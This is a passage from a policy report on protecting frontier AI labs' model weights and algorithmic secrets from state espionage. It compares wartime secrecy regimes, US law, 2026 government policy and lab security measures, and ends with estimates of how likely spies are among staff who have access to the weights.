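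In June 1959 the court ruled for Greene on the narrow ground that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorized the Defense Department to take away a person's livelihood using evidence the person could not challenge. The court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a program if one of them did authorize it.

Eisenhower supplied the missing authority in February 1960 with an executive order that entitled contractors' employees to written reasons, a chance to reply, and a hearing with a lawyer before the loss of a clearance became final. They could usually cross-examine their accusers, but the government could still protect some confidential informants. An agency head could also skip the procedure if it would endanger national security. Greene returned to court for his lost earnings and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Greene v. United States* (1964), almost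 11 years after his dismissal.

The order probably did little to slow urgent security measures, because officials could suspend a person's access while the case continued. It also made mistakes easier to correct, which mattered to companies as well as employees. Greene's employer, for example, called his loss "a serious blow" and had no way to examine the evidence against him.

### Whether an AI lab could copy the model

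The U-2 and CORONA were easier to protect than an existing AI company would be.

| | U-2 project at Lockheed | Frontier AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The CIA, supported by the Air Force | The public, companies and governments |
| People at the center | 81 in the Skunk Works | About 2,000 with broad access to research secrets, by Dean's estimate |
| Product | A few aircraft at guarded bases | Models that outsiders use online |
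| Earlier openness | A proposal shown mainly to officials | Years of published research, and staff who move between companies |

The CIA was Lockheed's only customer for the U-2, so it could set the security rules in the contract and pay for them. Lockheed lost no other sales by keeping the plane secret. An AI lab earns most of its money from customers who have no interest in protecting it from spies, and security restrictions that slow its products could send those customers to a competitor.

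Johnson and Bissell's greatest advantage was probably that they chose a new team. They could pick people before telling them anything important, so they did not have to decide what to do with someone who already knew the secrets and then failed a check. An AI lab would often face this problem, especially with foreign researchers who cannot get clearances. The lab also has 2,000 people, about 25 times as many as the Skunk Works team, and any of them could leak secrets as Boyce did.

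Lockheed also had no reason to advertise the U-2 or let strangers use it, whereas a lab that sells access to its models has to do both.

But Lockheed was a large company that sold airliners and other military planes, and only the Skunk Works operated this way. A lab could likewise set up a small, separate unit with the government as its only customer, train a model there that it never sold, and protect the weights from the first day. It could also avoid conspicuous new orders by diverting computing power from its ordinary data centers, much as the Air Force diverted engines.

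Algorithmic secrets would be harder to isolate, because hundreds of colleagues outside the unit would already know the methods it started with, and some of them would later join other companies. CORONA had a milder version of this problem. The Air Force and its contractors had studied reconnaissance satellites for years before the program went secret, but a rival that knew the general idea still had to build rockets, cameras and recovery capsules. If another AI lab learned a better training method, it might be able to use it on computers it already owned.

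The lab's commercial models would also remain outside a separate unit. If those models were nearly as capable as the secret one, a foreign intelligence service could steal them instead.

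## Wartime powers that private AI labs lack

Lockheed kept the U-2 secret largely through its contract and its choice of staff, but the wartime programs also relied on legal powers that no company has. Officials could open mail, take land, tap telephones, stop people from changing jobs and draft a suspected spy into the military.

### What wartime law allowed

The Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to pass national defense information to a foreign government, punishable by up to 20 years in prison in peacetime and by death in wartime. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg began their conspiracy during World War II, so a judge could sentence them to death, and the government executed them in 1953. The Act let security officers threaten careless employees with serious punishment, but it did not deter committed spies who expected to go undetected.

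Congress also passed the First War Powers Act, which became law 11 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor and let the president censor mail, cables and radio messages between the United States and other countries. The Office of Censorship eventually employed more than 14,000 people, most of them checking these messages. Its press code was voluntary. The law did not cover letters sent within the country. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that officials at Los Alamos therefore had to present mail censorship there as something the scientists had agreed to.

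The Army could also take land before its owners had agreed on a price. In October 1942 it began acquiring about 59,000 acres in Tennessee for the Oak Ridge plants. Some of the roughly 1,000 families who lived there had only a few weeks to leave. Once they were gone, the Army had a large closed area where it could control every road.

Even in wartime, a 1934 law restricted wiretapping, and the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using the results in federal trials. In May 1940 President Roosevelt secretly authorized taps on suspected spies anyway. Investigators could therefore learn a good deal that they could not use in court, which was one reason to remove suspects without a trial.

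The draft was the most useful way to control where suspects went after they were dismissed. According to FAS, it let the Army keep some of the dismissed Berkeley suspects in harmless posts under regular observation. One of them, the physicist Rossi Lomanitz, lost his draft deferment in 1943, days after the laboratory had promoted him. The Army had sent another suspect, the Chicago chemist Clarence Hiskey, to northern Canada, and later moved him to the Pacific, where he would have no chance to pass on what he knew. A company that dismisses a suspect today cannot control where that person goes next.

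Controls on changing jobs affected many more people. From 1943 a worker in an essential industry generally needed a certificate from their current employer or a government employment office before another essential employer could hire them. The government wanted to stop firms from competing for scarce labor, but the rule also made it harder for people to take secrets from one company to another.

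Britain went further and acted earlier. Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act on 24 August 1939, ten days before Britain declared war, and officials had drafted many of the regulations in peacetime. Regulation 18B let the home secretary detain people without trial for suspected hostile associations, and Britain was holding more than 1,000 people under it by the summer of 1940. From March 1941, workers in essential jobs could not quit without an official's permission.

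Britain's Official Secrets Act of 1911 covered ordinary leaks as well as spying, making it a crime to disclose almost any official information without permission, however trivial. Its penalties for spying were milder than the American ones. Klaus Fuchs received the maximum of 14 years in 1950 and served nine.

### The Soviet bomb project

The Soviet Union protected its bomb project with police powers that Britain and the United States did not use on their own scientists. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the project under a committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. In 1946 the government chose Sarov, a small town about 250 miles east of Moscow, for the weapons laboratory, then fenced it off and removed it from maps. Staff could not leave without permission, even for holidays. Prisoners did much of the construction at the project's sites. A June 1947 decree set a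 penalty of 8 to 12 years in a labor camp for officials who disclosed state secrets.

American intelligence learned little about the Soviet bomb project's progress. On 1 July 1949 the CIA estimated that the earliest the Soviet Union could have a bomb was mid-1950 and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the most probable date.

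Secrecy was only partly responsible for the mistake. American analysts underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could obtain and did not know how much Fuchs and the other spies had passed on. Police control could not hide the test itself. On 3 September an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it over the North Pacific, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. From 1957, U-2s photographed some of the closed sites. The Soviet case suggests that extreme control over people can hide a program's progress for years, but no democratic government should accept the suffering this causes.

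### What a US lab can do today

| Purpose | Wartime government | US lab in 2026 | US government in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish disclosure | Espionage Act | Sue, or ask prosecutors to bring a trade secrets case | Prosecute under espionage or trade secrets law |
| Read communications | Foreign mail censorship, secret wiretaps | Monitor its own systems and devices | Tap suspected foreign agents, usually with a court order |
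| Close off a site | Rapid land seizure | Buy or lease land and control entry | Take land, with compensation |
| Keep staff from leaving | Job certificates | Offer better pay and enforce confidentiality | No general power |
| Move a suspect | The draft | Dismiss the person | No draft unless Congress restores it |
| Make information secret | Military classification | Mark it confidential | Classify what it owns or controls |

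Trade secret law is the closest thing a lab has to the Espionage Act. Courts have generally applied the Espionage Act only to information the government kept secret, so it may not cover a lab's private research. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 does cover trade secrets, with a maximum of 15 years in prison for stealing one to benefit a foreign government and 10 years for ordinary commercial theft. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a lab's carelessness could weaken the case.

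In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Ding had begun copying files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account in May 2022, and Google noticed about 19 months later, in December 2023. Most of the atomic spies went undetected for longer, but 19 months is a long time in AI development. Arnold (2025) cites the case in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* as an example of American authorities catching spies only after they are inside.

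Several employment laws limit what a lab can do before a theft. Most have national security exceptions, but a company can rarely use them on its own authority.

**Polygraphs.** The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests to applicants or staff. A lab investigating a specific loss, including one from industrial espionage, can ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to what was lost and the lab reasonably suspects them of involvement. It cannot fire the employee merely for refusing. Federal agencies such as the NSA, the CIA and the FBI can test contractors' employees who do secret work for them, so a lab would need the government as a customer for its staff to be screened routinely. Screening might not help, since polygraphs produce many false results.

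**Citizenship and national origin.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by national origin, so a lab cannot exclude everyone born in China. The Immigration and Nationality Act also stops employers from preferring citizens over most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. It does not protect people on temporary work visas in the same way, though other civil rights laws may. Both acts allow exceptions required by a law or executive order, and the immigration act also allows those required by a government contract. Neither act makes an exception for a lab's own judgment that foreign staff are risky. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a federal complaint that it had used export rules to justify unnecessary demands on non-citizens.

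**Moving to a competitor.** California, where most of the leading labs are based, voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The main exceptions concern the sale of a business, and there is none for national security. Federal trade secret law also bars courts from blocking a new job merely because of what a person knows. A lab can sue someone who takes files, but proving that a researcher has used a remembered method is much harder. This is probably the largest gap between a lab's power to protect algorithmic secrets and a wartime government's.

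**Whistleblowers.** A confidentiality agreement cannot stop an employee from giving trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Since January 2026, California has also barred frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The same law lets labs remove trade secrets and national security information from the safety documents they must publish. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most of the state and international AI frameworks it compares include whistleblower protections, and that nearly all require security measures such as protecting model weights. Labs can meet both requirements, because employees can report a danger to a regulator without giving anyone the weights.

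A lab still has considerable control over its own computers. It can limit who can access the weights, record what those people do, search company laptops and require two people to approve a transfer. These powers protect weights better than they protect algorithmic secrets.

### What the government could add without a war

The government's simplest option is to become a customer. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. This generally excludes a model that a lab trained with its own money for ordinary customers, but would include one trained under a classified contract. The company would then need a facility clearance, which is government approval to hold classified information. To grant one, the government clears the company's senior managers, inspects its security and checks whether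 foreign owners could influence it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken money from investors tied to Gulf governments, so the ownership check could take some negotiation.

A contract would also give a lab some of the exceptions it lacks. The lab could exclude people without a clearance from a post, and the government could require polygraphs. But these rules would apply only to the contracted work, and only if the lab chose to take the contract.

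Export rules could apply to labs that refused one. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so a lab would need a license before showing a controlled method to a Chinese researcher on a work visa. These rules exempt permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, so they would not cover many foreign-born staff.

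The Commerce Department can restrict exports quickly because it does not have to invite public comment before issuing an export rule, and it can impose a license requirement on one company by letter, as it did for Nvidia's most advanced chips in August 2022. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Export law generally exempts published information. This exemption would give little protection to a lab's competitors abroad, but it would let academic researchers keep publishing.

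A third tool, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the patent office withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. It applies even to inventions the government did not fund, and an inventor who disobeys can face two years in prison. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978 the government imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, but withdrew it within months, after his university protested publicly.

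The Act works poorly for AI labs because the government mostly learns of inventions through patent applications. A lab can avoid the process by keeping its methods as trade secrets, and it would not normally try to patent model weights.

### Information secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a much stronger form of secrecy. It established a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about making atomic weapons, producing their materials and using those materials for power. Without any official having to classify it, such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government releases it. The government interprets this rule as covering ideas from people who do not work for it. The Act's penalties originally included death.

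Even after Hiroshima, the atomic energy law took about ten months to enact, from the first bill in October 1945 to Truman's signing of a different one on 1 August 1946. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was still debating, and helped supporters of strict secrecy.

The Act did affect private research. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, working for the company KMS, developed ideas for producing fusion energy by firing lasers at tiny fuel pellets. The Atomic Energy Commission treated them as Restricted Data because they were related to hydrogen bomb physics. After a dispute, the Commission let KMS continue in 1971 under contract, at the company's own expense. This is a close parallel to an AI lab, since KMS had private money and its own discovery but could pursue it only on the government's terms.

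Arnold, a political scientist who has written critically about government secrecy, proposes something similar for the most dangerous AI. The proposal would treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets, require federal clearances for the staff, and exempt low-risk models. A task force would set the thresholds, using factors such as a model's ability to plan and make decisions without people.

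The best-known test of the atomic law showed how hard it is to apply to outsiders. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country that was already close to building a hydrogen bomb.

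The injunction lasted less than six months. Researchers helping the defense found that the government had mistakenly put a revealing weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described the design in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

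The government had won an order against a publisher, which it had failed to do over the Pentagon Papers in 1971. But it could not stop other people from working out the same idea, and by suing it had confirmed that Morland was broadly right. No appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress information that a private citizen has worked out independently.

An AI version of Restricted Data would have the same problem with algorithmic secrets. Thousands of researchers around the world work on training methods, and some would rediscover a classified method independently. Weights are better suited to classification because nobody can recreate a particular model's weights from public papers. A law limited to the weights of the most capable models would also restrict speech less. It would still be expensive, since a lab forbidden to sell a model it had paid to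 train would probably demand compensation.

### The civil-liberties objections

Opponents of such powers have good historical evidence that rules against spies have often fallen hardest on people with foreign ties, as they did on Qian Xuesen. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to China. The department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022 and ended the program a month later, after critics had argued that it encouraged bias. Many leading AI researchers were born in China, so a similar campaign could drive away people the labs need.

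Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued, and the government refused to release the accident report because the plane had been testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. An AI lab or agency could similarly use classification to hide a dangerous model's faults from the public.

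These cases are reasons to keep security rules narrow, but they do not rule out stronger security for model weights. A clearance requirement for the few hundred people who can copy the weights would do much less harm than one for a whole company. Hearings like those contractors' employees gained in 1960 would help correct mistakes. Independent inspectors with clearances could examine faults that a lab had to keep from the public.

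### US policy in December 2026

The US government has so far relied on voluntary agreements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which directed the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

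The order includes a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft, but it does not set security standards for the labs. Its specific protections, such as those against insiders, apply when a lab gives the government access to a model.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that voluntary rules could become expected as more companies joined, and noted that developers might not know in advance whether a model would meet a classified threshold. The administration finished its review framework by 1 August but showed it only to selected companies. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), more than 25 groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, arguing that the secrecy helped the largest labs. The government has good reason to hide test questions that reveal how to attack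 computers, but less reason to hide the review procedure.

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no dates at first. The companies have since agreed on some with a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

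- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. None of the dated commitments specifically concerns foreign spies. An auditor might examine how a lab protects its weights, but hiring one by December 31 will not make the weights harder to steal, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

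*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), draws on seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care to compare how much security different arrangements could achieve. It rates self-regulation with government help lowest for both security and compliance. Only standards enforced under a new law receive its highest rating, partly because a regulator could inspect labs, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations. Such a law would also impose the heaviest costs. The ratings are the researchers' judgments about regimes that do not yet exist, but the difference between a voluntary promise and an enforceable rule seems real.

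Mitch and colleagues suggest that even without a new law, the government could give labs more access to its personnel vetting and to its teams that test defenses by attacking them. Vetting staff and testing defenses this way are two of the things a lab cannot easily do for itself.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

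- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside labs and make models meet federal safety standards. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that it would include civil penalties and let states adopt stricter rules.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a license before a lab could release an advanced model.
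- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organizations to check the labs.

These bills mainly address what models might do, though some proposals deal with theft directly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counted unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident even if no harm followed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Another House bill would have the Government Accountability Office audit how labs protect their weights, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Arnold supports the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a 2025 proposal that would have the NSA write a security guide for the most sensitive AI systems. A guide or an audit could expose weaknesses, but neither would give a lab the power to vet its staff as a wartime government could.

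Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of the bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the SAFE AI Act became law, the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

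## How far the record supports quick hardening of AI labs

Among the specialists who have written most about protecting AI models, the optimists claim only that a lab could switch to strong security within months if people had already done the preparation. None of them claims that a government could quickly secure a lab without that preparation. The shortest estimate for raising a lab from roughly its present defenses to Security Level 5 (SL5) is Dean's 12 months, and most others are longer.

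### Who claims speed

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government-grade security in his essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that no company on its own can keep out Chinese intelligence. He cites a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal a lab's model weights if that were its top priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. Aschenbrenner would keep the models in data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, and the NSA or a similar agency would keep attacking the defenses to test them.

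"The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will mobilize suddenly once it takes the danger seriously, much as Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks of the pandemic's arrival in spring 2020. It forecasts a national project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. AI companies might work for the project as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the military.

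But Aschenbrenner expects security to take longer to arrive than money. He thinks protecting model weights will need new hardware, redesigned data centers and several rounds of trial and error. He also predicts that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He warns that suddenly imposing strict security where little exists would slow research much more than building it up gradually, so his views do not support waiting.

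His history is weaker than his forecast of the work involved. He writes that secrecy about fission came "just in time", which is fair for Germany, since American physicists withheld the carbon measurement that might have helped it. But the Soviet Union had sources in both British and American research before the US Army took over.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Dean's forecast supplements, tells a similar story in fictional form. An American lab starts tightening its security with government help in early 2027, but Chinese intelligence steals the weights of its best model before the changes take effect. The government then adds military and intelligence staff to the lab's security team. Even after vetting and dismissals, one spy, an American citizen, keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing. The scenario is not evidence, but it evidently reflects a judgment that a theft was more likely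 to cause serious hardening than to follow it.

RAND (2024) based its five security levels on interviews with 32 experts. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services, each of which can run more than 100 such operations a year. The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

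RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the work might take years, so a lab that needs to rise several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures immediately, alongside the basic ones. The experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

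Algorithmic secrets may be even harder to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply RAND's security levels to them. At the top level, staff could discuss the most sensitive methods only at approved sites, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Los Alamos was fenced and restricted travel, but Oppenheimer insisted on letting its scientists combine their results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to do the same.

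Several kinds of protection are "unlikely to be quickly spun up when circumstances change", according to one paper. Hardened buildings need specialized construction and official approval, which can take years. These judgments are informed opinions rather than measurements, since they come from a workshop with 20 participants and eight interviews.

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years from being able to do it. To shorten that wait, Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a national program over two to three years to develop secure hardware and software, better staff screening, and protected data centers, even if labs did not use all of them immediately. A small government facility could also take in a model found to be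 dangerous only after a lab had trained it. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, comes closest to promising quick hardening. The task force brings together about 50 people from AI labs, chip companies, data center operators and government. It wants American labs to be able to reach SL5 in the coming years and to "activate SL5 within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". The 3-6 month goal is for a lab that already has the designs and prototypes. The task force also thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

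| Source | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force | 3–6 months | The preparation is already complete |
| Dean | About 12 months | A top-priority government effort, starting from level 3 |
| Nevo | Years | Today's technology, with a national program of 2–3 years to prepare |
| Situational Awareness | Probably many years | New hardware and data center designs for protecting weights |

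The estimates start from different points, so they conflict less than they seem to. If three to six months of activation follow a two- or three-year program, hardening takes at least 27 months from the decision to begin. Only Dean's figure supports something like quick hardening without long preparation, and that figure is longer than the American lead that Sacks estimated.

Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison, though she grants that it usefully draws attention to the danger of giving a few individuals enormous responsibility. A nuclear weapon does its harm when a leader launches it, whereas an AI model may do harm after its release, through the people who use it. She quotes two experts who found "no comparable analog" in nuclear weapons to releasing such a capability to the public. Hardening would therefore not remove every risk, since a lab that protected its weights perfectly would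 still have to worry about what its customers did with the model. Theft is still serious, because a thief who has the weights can also remove the lab's restrictions on the model.

### Security at the labs in late 2026

The labs have started to build something like a counterintelligence service. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce-tracking company. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

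Anthropic made 56 hires in under three years, while the Manhattan Project's counterintelligence detachment had 162 places when the Army activated it. The Army could transfer trained investigators, but labs have to recruit them. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds the supply. A sudden national effort would worsen the shortage, since every lab and several government agencies would be looking for the same specialists.

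OpenAI has also divided up its offices with "tented spaces", turnstiles and separate areas for public and private meetings, according to a Financial Times account relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The company has recruited from the CIA, and a former FBI official runs its corporate security. Meta has put its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

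Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its staff. In a filing before its stock market listing, it said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and would probably continue to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees.

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive conference room. Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, describes the device as a $14 circuit board, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to Ma, the Justice Department alleged that the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to its weights. If the allegation is true, an employee could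 threaten the company's other secrets without access to the weights, since executives might discuss research methods, security plans or acquisitions in such a room.

The same month, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software. They said they had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. Salary records are much less valuable than weights, but an intelligence service could use them to find employees who might be open to a bribe.

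Executives are also targets. In November Jensen Huang lost his position as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board did not think the affair had compromised company secrets, and China denied any espionage. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an executive who is emotionally involved may not listen when a security officer raises concerns. A lab's security staff also usually work for the executive they would have to question, whereas Groves had the authority to order Oppenheimer to name a contact.

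On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended) and that no incident had prompted it. This shows that a leading lab will give up some time for security without a government order. Six weeks may be enough to fix known weaknesses, but it is far less than even the most optimistic estimate of the time needed to reach SL5.

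All these measures help most against dishonest employees, thieves and ordinary criminals. The security reviews made public in December still rated OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than level 3. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly wrote in August 2026 that AI companies cannot currently prevent a well-resourced state from taking their weights.

### Where the wartime comparison fails

Soviet intelligence needed Fuchs, a courier and a meeting place to get Fuchs's papers. A hacker can attack an AI lab from another country, try many routes at once, and fail repeatedly without risking arrest. RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, and Groves's fences and badges would stop few of them. The methods include exploiting flaws that a software maker has not yet discovered, using stolen passwords and tampering with a supplier's equipment.

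In this respect an AI lab resembles the German navy more than Los Alamos. German investigators kept concluding that Enigma was secure while the British read its messages from hundreds of miles away. A lab's security team could make the same mistake if it saw no intruder and concluded that nothing had been stolen.

The large size of model weights helps defenders somewhat. Copying a two-terabyte file over a connection that carries one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If hardware limited all outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying it would take about 23 days, which would give the lab much more time to notice. But a lab might not be able to work within such a limit. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits would be extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail and seriously hamper legitimate use.

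Los Alamos also had the advantage of being new, so the Army could fence the site before most of the scientists arrived and decide what each building was for. AI labs wrote much of their software when they were small research companies, and they rely on a lot of outside code. According to Nevo, a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines. Any of it might contain a flaw that lets an attacker in, so adding guards and clearances would leave much of the problem unsolved.

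A lab could avoid some of this by moving the weights to a new, isolated system, but it would then have to decide how to serve its customers. RAND's level 5 would keep weights on a completely isolated network except when a model is in production use, and RAND says that securing production use still requires research. Nevo told AI Frontiers that cryptographers, by contrast, have decades of experience with keys that people can use 100 million times without revealing them.

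The wartime programs also faced less competition for staff than AI labs do. Scientists put up with Los Alamos partly because their countries were at war, and they had few comparable places to go. An AI researcher can choose among several rich American companies and, in many cases, employers abroad. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Foreign staff who could not get clearances would have the most reason to leave.

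Researchers who leave AI labs take algorithmic secrets with them. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even the least capable attackers could feasibly get secrets from former employees. A researcher could explain some of the most valuable methods in a half-hour call. Aschenbrenner points out that trading firms keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour. This is encouraging, but many trading firms can pay departing staff to stay out of the business for months, under agreements that California labs generally cannot enforce.

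Late security would still be worth having, because algorithmic secrets lose value quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival using methods 16 months out of date would need about four times as much computing power as the lab to reach the same performance. A lab that stopped leaks today could not recover what former employees know, but that knowledge would become less useful as the lab improved its methods.

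### How many people have access

The quickest useful measure is probably to reduce the number of people who can reach the model weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, independently of the others. The chance that a group of 200 has no spies is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one spy is about 18%. In a group of 5,000, the chance of at least one is about 99%.

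The same calculation with other rates and group sizes gives these chances of at least one spy:

| Share who are spies | 30 people | 200 people | 2,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 2% | 18% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 18% | 86% | 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 14% | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The bottom row uses Dean's assumption that 0.5% of employees with privileged access are spies. At that rate, even a group of 200 would probably include a spy, and a lab would have to limit access to a few dozen people to make that unlikely. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others thought such a limit was impractical or unnecessary.

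Cutting access may be easier than it sounds. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most lab work does not require reading the full weights of the best model. Employees can use the model through a program that returns its answers but never lets them copy the weights. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that thousands of people across the labs knew the most important algorithmic secrets, although perhaps only dozens at a given lab needed the details of any one breakthrough.

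Staff turnover increases the number of people who have had access. If 40 of the 200 people leave each year and the lab replaces them, 400 people will have had access after five years. If 1 person in 1,000 is a spy, the chance that at least one of them was a spy rises from 18% to 33%. The lab can end a person's access to the weights on the last day of work, but that person will still know the training methods.

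Nobody knows the true rate. The historical figure leaves out undiscovered spies and rests on very few cases. With three known spies in a group of about 500, finding one more would raise the rate by a third. The rate also depends on how hard foreign services try. They are likely to try harder as AI models become more valuable, so a figure that was right in 2024 could be far too low in 2027.

Spies are also not independent of one another. Julius Rosenberg recruited friends and a relative, and several members of Oscar Seborer's family apparently worked for the same network. If spies always came in pairs, the chance of having any among 200 people would fall from 18% to about 10%, but any lab with one spy would also have a second. Intelligence services also target the people with the best access, so cutting a group from 5,000 to 200 could raise the share of spies among those who remained. The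 real benefit would then be smaller than the table's figures.

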